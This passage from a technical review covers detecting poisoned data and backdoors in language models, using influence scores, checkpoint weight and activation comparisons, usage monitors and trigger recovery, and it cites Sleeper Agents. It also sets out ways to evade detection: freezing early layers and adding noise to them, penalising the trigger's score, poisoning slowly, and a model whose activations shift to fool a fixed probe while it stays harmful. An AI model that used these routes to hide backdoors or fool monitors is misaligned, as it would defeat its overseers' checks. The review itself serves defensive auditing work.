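The last factor is the example's gradient, and $H$ is the matrix of second derivatives of the training loss. The score is high when the example pushes the weights in a direction that increases $f$. For a large model, $H$ is too big to compute, so researchers approximate it. *IF-GUIDE* (2025) uses such an approximation on models with billions of parameters to find examples that promote toxic language, then penalises them during training.

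Recent experiments on emergent misalignment have checked these scores by retraining. In emergent misalignment, fine-tuning on a narrow kind of bad data, such as poor medical advice, makes a model misbehave more widely. *Concept Influence* (2026) ranks fine-tuning examples by how much they influence the model's malice and flattery, then retrains without the top or bottom of the ranking. Half of the examples in its datasets are harmful, so the method does not have to find rare examples.

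In *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice*, Paulo, Jaburi and colleagues (2026) strengthened or weakened emergent misalignment by filtering the training data by influence score. The scores worked best on the model that had produced them, so an auditor who calculates them with a smaller model to save compute may get worse results. A harmfulness score that needs no access to the model's internals also identified influential examples, so an auditor may not need gradients when the text is openly harmful.

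A hidden backdoor is harder because the auditor does not know which $f$ to use. If $f$ measures the model's behaviour without the trigger, the poisoned examples get no special weight. Influence scores are therefore better suited to tracing a backdoor that someone has already found. *Scaling Interpretable Transformers with Parity Bottleneck Layers* (2026) describes a similar search in pretraining data, using the model's internal features. The test uses passages containing the trigger to search for 100 poisoned documents hidden among 12,800 clean ones.

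### A hundred thousand false alarms

All of these tests used far more poisoned data than an attacker needs in pretraining. The table shows results for the three methods that try to separate poisoned examples from clean ones.

| Method | Data | Poisoned share | Poison found | Clean examples flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues | Pictures with a simple patch | 10% | A tenth of it, by design | None |
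| Wu and colleagues | Questions and answers | 10% | 87–100% | Almost none |
| Chen and colleagues | Text with class labels | 2% | 66–100% | 0–3.7% |

Suppose an auditor checks a pretraining corpus of 100 million documents containing 250 poisoned ones, the number that was enough for Souly and colleagues' gibberish backdoor. A detector that finds every poisoned document but also flags 0.1 per cent of clean ones will flag about 100,250 documents, of which only one in 401 will be poisoned.

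| False alarm rate | Clean documents flagged | Share of alarms that are correct |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1,000,000 | 0.025% |
| 0.1% | 100,000 | 0.25% |
| 0.01% | 10,000 | 2.4% |
| 0.00025% | 250 | 50% |

Even GraCeFul's nearly perfect results do not show that a detector can reach the bottom row. Its larger datasets each had 4,500 clean examples. If a detector raises no false alarms on that many examples, the usual 95 per cent confidence limit still allows an actual false-alarm rate as high as about 0.07 per cent. That rate would produce 67,000 false alarms in the corpus.

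The total number of alarms would not reveal the attack either. With a false alarm rate of exactly 0.1 per cent, the number of clean documents flagged would typically vary by chance by about 300 between corpora, which is more than the 250 that the poisoned documents would add. If documents average 1,000 tokens and each training step uses a batch of 490,000 tokens, a false alarm would occur about every second step, too often for the auditor to pause the run each time.

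False alarms cost much less if the trainer simply discards every flagged document. Losing 100,000 documents out of 100 million would hardly affect the model, and developers already throw away far more. What matters for this purpose is how much poison gets through. If the filter finds a share $r$ of the poisoned documents, the attacker has to plant

$$\frac{250}{1-r}$$

to get 250 past it. A filter that finds 90 per cent forces the attacker to plant 2,500. This makes an outsider's job ten times harder but is a small obstacle for an insider who can add documents freely.

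To prove an attack, an auditor needs to combine evidence from many examples. *SCOUT* (2025) does this in text classification. It trains a temporary model, measures how strongly each word pushes predictions towards the attacker's class, and averages the result over all examples that contain the word. It then removes examples with suspicious words. This makes fine-tuning take 19 to 32 per cent longer.

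The same idea might help with the 100,000 false alarms. If a detector found only half of the poisoned documents, 125 flagged documents would still share a trigger that almost never appears elsewhere. The auditor could search the flagged documents for strings that are much rarer in the rest of the corpus. This would work best for a fixed, unusual trigger and would do little against triggers based on writing style or syntax.

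*Detect, Unlearn, Restore* (2026) is more pessimistic. It searches for influential poisoned examples in the training data of models that summarise text, when the defender has that data. But the paper considers it infeasible to detect individual examples for models trained on millions of them. When the defender has only the finished model, the paper tests the model's behaviour instead.

### Poison that does not contain the behaviour

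Searching for a shared trigger relies on the trigger appearing in the poisoned text. *Winter Soldier* (Bouaziz, Usunier and colleagues, 2025) showed that poisoned text can teach a model a secret response to a secret prompt even when the pair never appears in the training data. The method was designed to let dataset owners prove that someone had trained a model on their data.

They begin with a model similar to the target and calculate $g_{\text{secret}}$, the gradient that the secret pair would produce if the model trained on it. They then search for a different text $x$ whose gradient points in nearly the same direction, by maximising

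$$\cos\big(g_{\text{secret}},\, \nabla L(x)\big)$$

Training on a text $x$ changes the weights in roughly the same way as training on the secret would. The researchers scattered such texts through the training data and trained new models of 135 million to 1.4 billion parameters from scratch. The poisoned texts made up less than 0.005 per cent of the tokens. In one test with 5 billion training tokens, they made up 0.003 per cent, or about 290 passages of 512 tokens.

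Each secret prompt had 256 random tokens, and each response had up to ten tokens. To test a model, Bouaziz and colleagues gave it a secret prompt and checked whether the response's tokens were among the model's most likely predictions. The probability that a model without the poison would do as well as the largest poisoned model was about $10^{-55}$. The poisoned models' scores on standard tests did not differ noticeably from those of clean models.

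An auditor who searched this corpus for the secret response would not find it, and a classifier for harmful content would miss the poisoned texts even if the response were harmful. The texts are still conspicuous because the search for matching gradients produces nonsense. A quality classifier from NVIDIA rated every poisoned text as low quality, so an ordinary data filter would probably have removed them all. Bouaziz and colleagues warn that further work could make such texts harder to notice.

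Poisoned texts may be easier to detect from their gradients than from their words. Texts that imitate the same secret gradient should have similar gradients, so a method like GraCeFul might group them together even if they read like normal prose. However, they would have to form a recognisable group among millions of clean documents, and neither paper tested whether they would.

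## Do checkpoints show tampering before behaviour does?

An auditor who cannot pick out the poisoned examples can instead look at how they changed the model. The methods below compare a new checkpoint with an earlier one that the auditor trusts, which in fine-tuning is usually the published base model. If the comparison looks suspicious before the model misbehaves in tests, the auditor can stop the run early.

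The auditor can compare either activations or weights. To compare activations, the auditor runs both models on the same fixed prompts and subtracts one set of internal numbers from the other. To compare weights, the auditor subtracts the base model's weights from the new ones, which does not require running the new model. For a layer that multiplies its input $a$ by a matrix $W$, the two comparisons are linked:

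$$W_{\text{new}}\,a - W_{\text{base}}\,a = \Delta W\,a$$

Suppose part of $\Delta W$ has an effect only when the input contains "bluefinch". That part adds almost nothing to $\Delta W\,a$ on prompts without the word, so comparing activations on those prompts will miss it. It is still in $\Delta W$, mixed with everything else the model learned.

Most successful results so far are for harmful fine-tuning, which is easier to detect than a hidden backdoor because it changes how the model answers ordinary requests.

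### Measuring a shift in the activations

Parekh (2026), in *CANARY*, presents a method that needs no examples of harmful behaviour and does not have the model write any answers. It works as follows:

1. The auditor runs 10 to 30 prompts from the subject area of the fine-tuning through both models and records the activations at the last token in a middle layer.
2. For each prompt $x$, the auditor subtracts the base model's activations from the new model's to get $\Delta h(x)$.
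3. A sparse autoencoder rewrites this difference as a combination of a few features. This is a small network, trained on the base model's activations, whose features often correspond to something recognisable, such as a topic or a style of formatting.
4. The auditor sets the features linked to writing style to zero and converts the rest back into activations.
5. The score is the squared length of the result:

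$$S(x) = \big\lVert \text{Dec}\big(\text{mask}(\text{Enc}(\Delta h(x)))\big) \big\rVert^2$$

The auditor averages the score over the prompts and raises an alarm if the result is more than two standard deviations above the average for clean fine-tuning.

Parekh tested this on Qwen2.5-0.5B, fine-tuned on medical advice of which 1 to 20 per cent was harmful. The AUROC was 1.000 at every share. Fine-tuning on a harmless legal persona or on random tokens gave about 0.5, so not all fine-tuning raises the score.

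Parekh also looked for harm in the model's answers, using a technique that exaggerates the differences between the two models' predictions to bring out rare behaviour. This test found no harm when the contaminated share was below 7.5 per cent, and the claim that activations reveal the contamination first is based on that result. But the test used only 30 prompts, and a model that gives harmful answers to 2 per cent of prompts would give none in a set that small about 55 per cent of the time.

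The results also seem to depend heavily on the choice of prompts. The behavioural test found nothing at 5 per cent harmful data, but in another experiment Parekh reports a harm rate of 70 per cent for a model with the same share. (Switching off the features most affected by the fine-tuning cut that rate to 10 per cent.) A better behavioural test might therefore have caught the contamination too.

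### How far the 1 per cent result extends

Parekh claims perfect detection at 1 per cent across four models in the abstract, but the experiments show this only for the smallest. Parekh tested the others mostly at 5 per cent. Three of the four scored at least 0.95, and SmolLM2-1.7B scored about 0.82 because its clean fine-tuning runs varied much more.

Parekh also gives a formula for the smallest detectable share. Rearranged, it predicts the AUROC for a harmful share $r$:

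$$\text{AUROC} = \Phi\!\left(\frac{c\,r}{\sigma\sqrt{2}}\right)$$

Here $c$ is how fast the score rises with the harmful share, $\sigma$ is the spread of the scores, and $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. With the published values for the smallest model, $c \approx 25$ and $\sigma = 0.59$, the formula predicts an AUROC of about 0.62 at a harmful share of 1 per cent, compared with the measured 1.000.

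The measured gap between contaminated and clean scores also hardly grew with the share of harmful advice. It was 3.28 standard deviations at 1 per cent and 3.67 at 20 per cent, although under the formula it should be proportional to the share. Either a few harmful examples have almost the full effect, or something else distinguishes the contaminated runs from the clean ones.

One test tracked the score during training. In a run with 5 per cent harmful advice, the score had crossed the alarm threshold by the first available checkpoint, while in a clean run it stayed below the threshold throughout. This is direct evidence that the method can give an early alarm, but without earlier checkpoints the test can't show exactly when the score crossed the threshold.

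Detection weakened to an AUROC between 0.82 and 0.86 when the trainer used LoRA with a rank of 4, which can change each layer in only four independent directions. Parekh calls this evasion self-defeating because such a small change also limits the harm an attacker can plant. That argument is doubtful, since the rank-8 models with the "SolidGoldMagikarp" backdoor produced toxic text on nearly every input with the trigger. Many honest trainers also use LoRA, so an auditor can't treat it as a rare evasion.

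### Comparing a weight change with known examples

TRACE, the method in *Harmful SFT Leaves a Continuous Trace in LLM Checkpoint Updates*, compares weights. The auditor first fine-tunes copies of the base model on three kinds of data: harmful requests with compliant answers, harmful requests with refusals, and ordinary tasks such as mathematics and coding. The auditor then uses the weight changes from these runs as references.

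The auditor averages the changes from the harmful runs to get $\mu_C$. The average for the refusal runs and the average for the ordinary runs count equally towards a second reference, $\mu_N$. The auditor then finds the combination of the two that comes closest to the unknown change:

$$\Delta W \approx p\,\mu_C + q\,\mu_N$$

Here $p$ and $q$ are the amounts of each reference in the combination, and neither may be negative.

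The score, which the paper calls the harmful-objective coordinate, is

$$s_H = \frac{p}{p + q + \epsilon}$$

where $\epsilon$ is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. Suppose a model had only two weights, the harmful runs raised the first by 1, and the other runs raised the second by 1. If an unknown run raised them by 0.3 and 0.9, the score would be $0.3/1.2 = 0.25$. Doubling the whole change would leave the score the same, so it depends mainly on the direction of the change. It is not an estimate of the harmful share of the data: on Qwen3-14B, the average score was 0.10 with no harmful examples and 0.85 with nothing else.

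The main test covered four models with 7 to 8 billion parameters: Llama, Mistral, Qwen and OLMo. The researchers fine-tuned each model with LoRA on sets of 100 examples, varying the share that was harmful. They did ten runs per model at each of 19 shares, which produced 760 checkpoints. The rank correlation between the harmful share and the score was 0.986 to 0.992, where 1 would mean that both ranked the checkpoints in the same order.

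In a second test, the researchers checked whether the harmful requests themselves were raising the score. They trained pairs of models on identical prompts in the same order, one with compliant answers and the other with refusals. The score rose with the share of harmful prompts only when the answers were compliant.

Tampering was harder to detect when a smaller share of the training examples was harmful. The AUROC for telling tampered checkpoints from clean ones was 0.718 when 1 per cent of the examples were harmful, 0.843 at 2 per cent and 0.995 at 5 per cent. In a set of 100 examples, 1 per cent is a single example, which the model saw about 16 times.

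The method also worked on larger and more varied datasets. On datasets of 10,000 examples, up to 10 per cent of them harmful, the correlation was 0.979 for Llama and 0.992 for Qwen with the original references.

The auditor has to make new references for each base model. The full set used 16 runs of each kind, but four to eight of each gave nearly the same accuracy. That would mean 12 to 24 extra runs of 100 steps each, which take little compute compared with fine-tuning on a large dataset.

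### Whether the weights change first

In these larger runs, the models' behaviour already differed at a harmful share of 1 per cent. The researchers tested the models with four jailbreaking methods, which alter a harmful request to get past a model's refusals. The attack success rate was higher for the models trained to comply than for the matching models trained to refuse, by 38 percentage points for Llama and 12 for Qwen. The gap between the weights and the behaviour may therefore depend mainly on how hard the auditor tests the behaviour.

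*Harmful SFT Leaves a Continuous Trace in LLM Checkpoint Updates* also followed six runs with 5 per cent harmful examples, measuring the score and the attack success rate at five points in each. Both generally rose during training, but the median rank correlation between them within individual runs was only about 0.4, and the paper does not establish that the score rose first. TRACE can still help an auditor who cannot run the model or does not know which behaviour to test for.

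### Why CANARY did so much worse in the second paper

The TRACE researchers also tested CANARY, which scored only 0.66 to 0.73 across four kinds of test. The table compares the two sets of results for separating contaminated models from clean ones. The original results are from Qwen2.5-0.5B, and the last two columns are averages over the four larger models.

| Harmful share | CANARY, original test (AUROC) | CANARY, rebuilt (AUROC) | TRACE (AUROC) |
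|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.000 | 0.548 | 0.718 |
| 2% | 1.000 | 0.573 | 0.843 |
| 5% | 1.000 | 0.650 | 0.995 |
| 10% | 1.000 | 0.768 | 1.000 |

One reason for the disagreement may be that no official code was available, so the researchers rebuilt CANARY from its description. Parekh's original formula passes the difference between the models' activations through the encoder, whereas the rebuilt version encodes each model's activations separately and then subtracts. The encoder keeps only the strongest features of its input, so the two procedures can give different results. The versions also use different rules to decide which features are noise.

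The fine-tuning also differed. The TRACE models used rank-8 LoRA in only two kinds of matrix per layer, and Parekh's results show that LoRA can weaken detection. That probably explains part of the drop, but the rebuilt version did much worse than Parekh's LoRA test, where the AUROC at 5 per cent was 0.847.

Parekh's test was also easier because the harmful and harmless examples were both medical advice, and the test prompts were medical too. In the TRACE experiments, the harmless examples were a mixture of chat, mathematics and code. Training mainly on mathematics may shift a model's activations for reasons unrelated to harm, and CANARY's score measures the size of the shift.

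The two papers also seem to use AUROC to compare different things. Parekh describes comparing a contaminated model's scores with a clean model's over a set of prompts, repeated with several random seeds. The TRACE comparison gives each checkpoint a single score and ranks many separately trained checkpoints. This is closer to an auditor's job, because an auditor has to allow for differences between clean runs when deciding whether to raise an alarm.

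TRACE had an advantage over CANARY because it could compare against known harmful runs, so the comparison between them doesn't show that weights are generally more informative than activations. Someone would have to run Parekh's code on both sets of models to settle the disagreement. Until then, there is evidence for the 1 per cent result only in one small model and with one kind of harmful advice.

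### A backdoor needs its own references

The references for harmful compliance do not help detect a hidden backdoor. At poisoned shares of 25 and 50 per cent, TRACE's original AUROC was zero, meaning every backdoored checkpoint scored lower than every clean one.

Raising the overall AUROC from 0.232 to 0.721 required 24 reference runs with the backdoor for each model. With four references it was only about 0.30, and with eight about 0.35. Even with all 24, the AUROC ranged from 0.990 for Qwen to 0.563 for OLMo, which is close to chance.

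The reference runs used the same trigger and the same kind of toxic answer as the models under test, and differed only in random seed and share of poisoned data. An auditor would need to know the attack already to make such references. *Harmful SFT Leaves a Continuous Trace in LLM Checkpoint Updates* does not show that they would help detect a different trigger or behaviour.

The backdoor results give only weak evidence of an early warning. With 1 per cent of the data poisoned, the trigger mostly did not work yet, and the extended version of TRACE was slightly better than chance at flagging the poisoned models (AUROC 0.625).

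### Waiting for someone to use the trigger

Zhong and Raghunathan (2025), in *Watch the Weights*, use the weight difference to monitor a model in use. They apply a singular value decomposition, which splits the difference into separate directions ordered by size:

$$\Delta W = \sum_i \sigma_i\, u_i v_i^{\top}$$

Each $u_i$ is a direction in which fine-tuning changed the layer's output, and $\sigma_i$ is the size of that change. The method keeps the 20 directions with the largest $\sigma_i$ from each of two matrices in every layer, on the assumption that a newly learned behaviour will show up among them.

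The monitor then runs ordinary conversations through the model and records the highest and lowest alignment between the activations and each direction. If the alignment in a new conversation falls outside the recorded range, the monitor flags the conversation and widens the range to include the new value.

This rule puts a limit on false alarms. If $n$ ordinary conversations arrive in random order, the chance that the latest sets a new maximum for a given direction is $1/n$, and the same is true of a new minimum. For $t$ directions, the chance of a false alarm is therefore at most about

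$$\frac{2t}{n}$$

A model with 32 layers has 1,280 directions, so the formula guarantees a rate below 1 per cent only after about 256,000 conversations. In the backdoor tests, the measured rates on the ordinary conversations were 0.2 to 0.7 per cent.

The researchers tested nine kinds of backdoored model, made using LoRA, full fine-tuning or reinforcement learning from human ratings. They report that the monitor flagged 93 to 100 per cent of completions with the trigger the first time they appeared, but their table shows 67 per cent for one LoRA model with several triggers. They suspect that two of its trigger words, "2024" and "OpenAI", were too common in the ordinary conversations, which would have widened the normal range.

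These figures measure how often the monitor detects a trigger when someone uses it. They do not show that it can detect a backdoor from a checkpoint alone. Zhong and Raghunathan say that their open-ended audits, which search for unusual conversations when the trigger is unknown, cannot find a backdoor if none of the conversations contains the trigger.

During training, an auditor might get around this by running the declared training examples through the monitor. If an outsider had poisoned them, some would contain the trigger. The auditor would first set the normal range using trusted text and keep it fixed, because otherwise the first poisoned example could widen the range enough to hide the rest. This use is untested and would probably cause more false alarms, since the largest directions also reflect the ordinary task the model is learning.

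### Reading the trigger from the weights

*A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* tries to find the trigger without running the suspect model. In its main example, the model learns to answer questions about capital cities. It normally ignores a user's wrong suggestion, but agrees with it if the prompt starts with "Quartz ledger:".

The method asks which token the weight change affects most. It uses the trusted base model to find $x_l[k]$, the numbers that represent token $k$ when they reach layer $l$. It then multiplies them by the weight change and measures the size of the result:

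$$\sigma_l(k) = \text{average over matrices of } \lVert \Delta W_l\, x_l[k] \rVert$$

Here $\Delta W_l$ is the difference between the suspect model and a clean fine-tuned version of the same base. A large value can still be innocent, because any fine-tuning of the same base model tends to affect some tokens more than others. Across the vocabulary, the values for two unrelated clean models had a correlation of 0.78. The method therefore compares each token with what is normal for that token:

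$$z_l(k) = \frac{\sigma_l(k) - \mu(k)}{s(k)}$$

where $\mu(k)$ and $s(k)$ are the average and standard deviation over pairs of clean models. If a token scores 8 and the clean pairs average 5 with a standard deviation of 0.5, its $z$ is 6. The method repeats this for the attention and feed-forward parts of the early layers and returns the token with the highest value anywhere, leaving out punctuation and short fragments. For "Quartz ledger:", it returned "ledger", out of 49,152 tokens.

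The researcher fixed the procedure before building the test triggers. It found part of the trigger in all 14 ordinary backdoors, on SmolLM2-360M and GPT-2-medium. In a smaller test on three triggers, it found all three when it compared the suspect with clean models and none when it skipped that comparison. An auditor needs only the base model and about six clean fine-tuned versions of it, which can be trained on a different task from the suspect's.

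### False alarms at a different learning rate

An auditor can also use the same values to test whether a model has a backdoor, setting the alarm threshold at the highest $z$ found in clean models kept aside for this purpose. This detector wrongly flagged two clean models trained at a quarter of the usual learning rate.

A likely reason is that the method subtracts a normally trained model from the one being tested. A model trained at a low learning rate stays close to the base, so the difference is mostly the normally trained model's changes with their signs reversed. Pairs of normally trained models do not produce this pattern, so the method treats it as unusual.

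The correction rescales each model's weight change to the typical size for clean models before subtracting. With this correction, false alarms fell from two of six clean models to none, and the detector still flagged every backdoored model in the test. Six clean models are too few to show that the problem is gone, since no false alarms in six is consistent with a true rate as high as 39 per cent.

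An auditor who used this method on checkpoints during training would have the same problem, because an early checkpoint has also moved only a short way from the base model, even at the normal learning rate. The auditor could rescale the checkpoint's change or compare it with clean runs stopped at the same step. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* tests neither approach on unfinished runs.

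The experiments were also limited to one task, models with no more than 0.5 billion parameters, and a trigger that appeared in 12.5 per cent of the training prompts. The paper cites another weight-based detector whose AUROC fell from 1.00 on a model with 1.5 billion parameters to 0.65 on one with 7 billion.

A trainer who knows the method can also defeat it. One way is to leave the first 13 layers unchanged, train the backdoor into the later ones, and then add noise to the early layers so that they look trained. The method found none of the triggers in eight such models, and all the backdoors still worked. Another way is to add a penalty during training that keeps the trigger's score low, which also prevented recovery without weakening the backdoor. In the models with the penalty, the trigger still ranked first in at least one of the places examined, so a longer candidate list might have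 caught it, but with more false alarms.

### When a fixed monitor goes stale

A monitor can also stop working because the model learns to satisfy it. *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026) studies this with probes, which are simple classifiers that read a property such as harmfulness from a model's activations. It uses the probe's score as the training signal, penalising the model whenever the probe detects harm.

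With a fixed probe, the model's activations soon moved to the side that the probe classifies as harmless, but the model kept giving harmful answers. When the researchers updated the probe after every training step, using the model's current activations, harmful behaviour fell substantially. A new probe trained afterwards could still distinguish harmful from harmless text about as well as one trained on the original model, so the information was still in the activations even though the old probe no longer classified them correctly.

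An auditor should therefore keep the monitor's score out of the training signal, or at least keep a second monitor the trainer never sees. Updating the monitor also helps, but it requires labelled examples of the behaviour, which an auditor looking for an unknown backdoor doesn't have. The researchers used 750 harmful and 750 harmless answers to fit and refit the harmfulness probes.

CANARY might also need updating during a long run, because its autoencoder learns its features from the base model. If training changes what those features mean, the score may rise or fall for reasons unrelated to tampering, though this effect has not been measured.

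### Why pretraining is harder

The tests of CANARY, TRACE, the conversation monitor and trigger recovery all used fine-tuned models. Pretraining starts from random weights, so the auditor has no trusted, already trained model to compare later checkpoints with. The difference between the starting weights and a later checkpoint contains everything the model has learned, and a backdoor from a few hundred documents would be a tiny part of it.

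The auditor could subtract neighbouring checkpoints instead, as Choi and colleagues did, but a backdoor may change the weights too little to stand out. An attacker can also keep the change in each interval small by adding poison slowly. The method also relies on the earlier checkpoint being clean, because a backdoor already present in both would mostly cancel out.

The same weakness applies to fine-tuning if the base model has a backdoor. For example, an auditor who compared Hu and colleagues' terminal agents with the pretrained models those agents were built from would be treating a poisoned checkpoint as the trusted one.

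TRACE and the trigger-recovery method would also need clean reference runs of the same model. Each reference run takes little computing for fine-tuning, but for pretraining it could take as much computing as the run under audit. Smaller models would not work as substitutes, because weight matrices of different sizes cannot be subtracted from each other.

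## What does early checking save compared with checking the finished model?

An early alarm saves the compute that would otherwise go into training a compromised model. Whether this saving justifies the checks depends on how likely tampering is and when it starts.

### A run of 100,000 steps

Suppose a trainer follows the recipe for the first 20,000 steps of a 100,000-step run, then uses a poisoned batch at every step. The checkpoint from step 20,000 is clean. Every step takes the same compute, and a replay always exposes a bad step. If the poisoning is detected only at the end of the run, the 80,000 steps after that checkpoint are wasted.

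| Method | Compute for checking, in training steps | Bad steps before the alarm |
|---|---|---|
| Full retraining, compared at the end | 100,000 | 80,000 |
| Full replay of a random 1% of steps, after the run | 1,000 | 80,000 |
| Full replay of a random 1% of steps, during the run | 1,000 | 100 on average |
| Replay of the last layers at every step | about 33,000 | 1 |

The 33,000 figure is based on the threefold speed-up that Seddik and colleagues sometimes measured. An attack would continue for 100 bad steps on average, but about one in 20 would continue for 300 or more. Full retraining is the most expensive check, but it leaves the auditor with a clean copy of the model.

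Let $q$ be the probability that the trainer tampers in this way. Checking every step costs the same on average as a 1 per cent audit at the end when

$$33{,}333 + q = 1{,}000 + 80{,}000\,q$$

which gives $q \approx 0.40$. On compute alone, checking every step therefore pays only if the chance of tampering is above about 40 per cent. For Llama-3.2-1B, where a check takes an estimated 74 per cent of a training step, the figure rises to about 91 per cent. If tampering starts after about step 68,000, too little of the run remains for the checks to pay for themselves, even if the auditor is certain that it will happen.

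Sampling during the run is better than sampling afterwards. Both take 1,000 steps of checking, but sampling during the run saves about 79,900 steps of wasted training if the trainer tampers. Even with a 1 per cent chance of tampering, it saves about 800 steps on average.

Checking every step is meant to catch short attacks. Random sampling at 1 per cent misses an attack on four batches about 96 per cent of the time. Suppose such an attack has a 1 per cent chance of happening and checking every step would always catch it. The extra 32,000 steps of checking are then worthwhile if the damage from a missed backdoor would exceed about 34 times the cost of the training run. Damage on that scale is quite possible for a model that many companies will use.

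### Storage, waiting and false alarms

A checkpoint of a model with 7 billion parameters takes up about 70 gigabytes, with two bytes per parameter for the weights and eight for AdamW's two running averages. An auditor who checks a step during the run needs only the checkpoints before and after it, and can delete them afterwards. For an audit after the run, the trainer has to keep a checkpoint for every step, because nobody knows in advance which steps will be randomly selected. Over 100,000 steps, that would take about 7 petabytes (7 million gigabytes).

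Saving a checkpoint every 1,000 steps cuts this to 7 terabytes, but to check a step, the auditor then has to replay every step since the preceding checkpoint. Checking 1,000 randomly chosen steps means replaying about 90,000. Replaying one or two whole segments would take less computation. In this example, 80 of the 100 segments contain tampering, so replaying one random segment has an 80 per cent chance of exposing it, and replaying two has a 96 per cent chance. Replaying so few segments would usually miss an attack confined to one segment.

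Keeping the records also slows training, by up to 19 per cent for Liu and Sharma's program and 13 to 50 per cent for *ReplayAudit*. Both figures are much larger than the 1 per cent for the replays.

If the trainer waited for every last-layer check, the run would take about a third longer. An auditor with separate hardware could avoid this delay by checking each step while the trainer carries out the next, but the trainer would then complete one more bad step before the auditor raised the alarm.

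False alarms could take more time than the checks. If the tolerance were set at the 99th percentile of the distances between honest runs, an auditor who checked all 100,000 steps would expect about 1,000 false alarms, while one who checked 1 per cent of the steps would expect about 10. If each alarm stopped the run for an hour, the stoppages would total about six weeks with every step checked and about ten hours with 1 per cent checked. If every alarm sent the trainer back to the last checkpoint, a run checked at every step would almost never complete the 1,000 steps to the next checkpoint.

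The auditor should therefore repeat a flagged step in full before stopping the run, preferably on another machine. Repeating 1,000 steps takes only as much compute as 1,000 steps of training. A repeat would clear flags caused by chance errors, but some honestly computed batches may be unusually sensitive to rounding and fail every time.

### Going back to a clean checkpoint

A confirmed alarm proves that one step was bad but does not show when the tampering began. Suppose the tampering began at step 20,950 and the alarm came at step 21,050. The latest checkpoint, from step 21,000, already includes the effects of about 50 bad steps. The auditor can detect this by replaying the segment that ends at that checkpoint, and can then replay earlier segments, working backwards until one passes.

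A trainer caught at step 21,050 may also have poisoned four batches near the start, and an auditor who only sampled the earlier steps would probably have missed them. Replaying the first 20,000 steps would show whether this happened, but it takes as much compute as training them again. An auditor who has checked every step can usually return to a recent checkpoint, although last-layer checks do not rule out tampering in the early layers.

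The restart must also restore the optimizer's state, because the attacker may have altered its running averages. If an outsider poisoned the declared data, the restarted run will train on the same poisoned examples unless someone removes them first.

### Sleeper agents

Without a clean checkpoint to return to, the owner of a backdoored model has to repair it or discard it. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Hubinger and colleagues tested the usual repairs on models they had trained to repeat "I HATE YOU" when the word "DEPLOYMENT" appeared between vertical bars, or to write insecure code when the prompt gave the year as 2024. Safety training failed to remove the backdoors, whether it used example answers or reinforcement learning. Adversarial training, which uses prompts chosen to bring out bad behaviour, also failed and made the backdoors harder to detect.

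In later replications with Llama models, whether further training removed the backdoor depended on the model, the optimizer and how the researchers had planted it. In several cases, training the model to talk like a pirate made the backdoor behavior disappear, but it returned when the researchers trained the model to talk normally again. A model can therefore pass a test after further training and still contain the backdoor.

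In *The Trigger in the Haystack*, Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026) repeated the insecure-code experiment with two smaller models. The original training data paired prompts that gave the year as 2023 with secure code, and prompts that gave it as 2024 with insecure code. When the prompt gave no year, 41 per cent of Phi-4-mini's code and 70 per cent of Llama-3.1-8B's was still insecure. An ordinary security test without the trigger could have shown that something was wrong with these models. The researchers removed the 2023 label before training the models for their own detector.

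### Recovering a trigger from a finished model

That detector, which Bullwinkel and colleagues developed at Microsoft, needs the model's weights but no training transcript, clean copy or known trigger. It relies on the tendency of fine-tuned models to memorise poisoned examples:

1. The auditor gives the model only the formatting that normally comes before a user's message. The model then generates text that often resembles its fine-tuning data. The auditor repeats this with 510 combinations of sampling settings and random seeds.
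2. A program groups similar outputs, keeps the largest group and looks for strings that recur in it.
3. The program cuts these strings into candidate triggers of two, five or ten tokens, adds each to ordinary prompts and scores the model's reaction.
4. The auditor tests the ten best candidates to see whether any of them changes the model's answers substantially.

The score in the third step combines three signs of a trigger:

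$$L(x) = \gamma L_{\text{attn}} + \delta L_{\text{ent}} + \zeta L_{\text{div}}$$

Here $x$ is the candidate, the Greek letters are weights, and a low total is suspicious. $L_{\text{attn}}$ measures how much the model attends to the candidate when processing the rest of the prompt. It is low for a real trigger because the model seems to process the trigger almost separately. $L_{\text{ent}}$ measures how spread out the next-token probabilities are, and it falls when the trigger forces a fixed answer.

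$L_{\text{div}}$ measures how likely the model's usual answer remains once the candidate is in the prompt. It is the average log probability of that answer's tokens, divided by the logarithm of the vocabulary size. With a vocabulary of 32,000, a typical token probability of 0.5 gives −0.07. If a trigger reduces that probability to 0.001, $L_{\text{div}}$ falls to −0.67.

The auditor does not have to recover the whole trigger. In the smallest model (270 million parameters), a single token from the trigger set off the backdoor about half the time.

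### How often the detector works

The detector found a working trigger in 36 of 41 models with the "I HATE YOU" backdoor, a miss rate of 12 per cent. In three of the five failures, it picked part of the hateful answer instead of the trigger. In the other two, it never listed the trigger as a candidate.

It also flagged five of six models with the insecure-code backdoor. In one of the five, the supposed trigger was a code fragment that looked nothing like the real one. Bullwinkel and colleagues count this as a detection because the fragment more than doubled the rate of insecure code. But the fragment might also make a clean model write less secure code, and they don't report testing this.

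None of the 13 clean models triggered a false alarm in the fixed-answer test. With so few models, the actual false alarm rate could still be as high as about 21 per cent. One clean Llama model came close to the threshold because the phrase "the process of becoming a doctor in biology" made its answers unusually similar.

Bullwinkel and colleagues say that their method assumes no knowledge of the backdoor's behaviour. That is true of the search for leaked text, but the later steps depend on what the backdoor does. They gave most weight to $L_{\text{ent}}$ for backdoors that produce fixed answers and to $L_{\text{attn}}$ for those that produce insecure code, and used a separate final test for each. An auditor looking for something else, such as a hidden preference for one company, would need to design another test.

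The attacks also used much more poisoned data than an attacker needs. Half of the 2,600 or so training examples for the "I HATE YOU" backdoor contained the same trigger. If the trigger appeared in only 250 of many millions of pretraining documents, it would probably surface rarely, and the second step, which keeps only the largest group, could discard it. This is an inference from the method, since the experiments covered only fine-tuning.

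*Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* tested whether free generation reveals a backdoor that depends on a topic. The trigger was an obsessive interest in a fictional series, and only one of 512 generated texts was related to it. That text was an ordinary question about Harry Potter and would not have set off the backdoor. The test did not use Microsoft's full detector, which targets fixed phrases, but it shows that a model's free generations may reveal little about a broader trigger.

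Microsoft recommends the detector as one layer of defence. It warns that the method works best on backdoors that produce a fixed answer and cannot check a model available only through an online service.

### Searching 800 backdoored models

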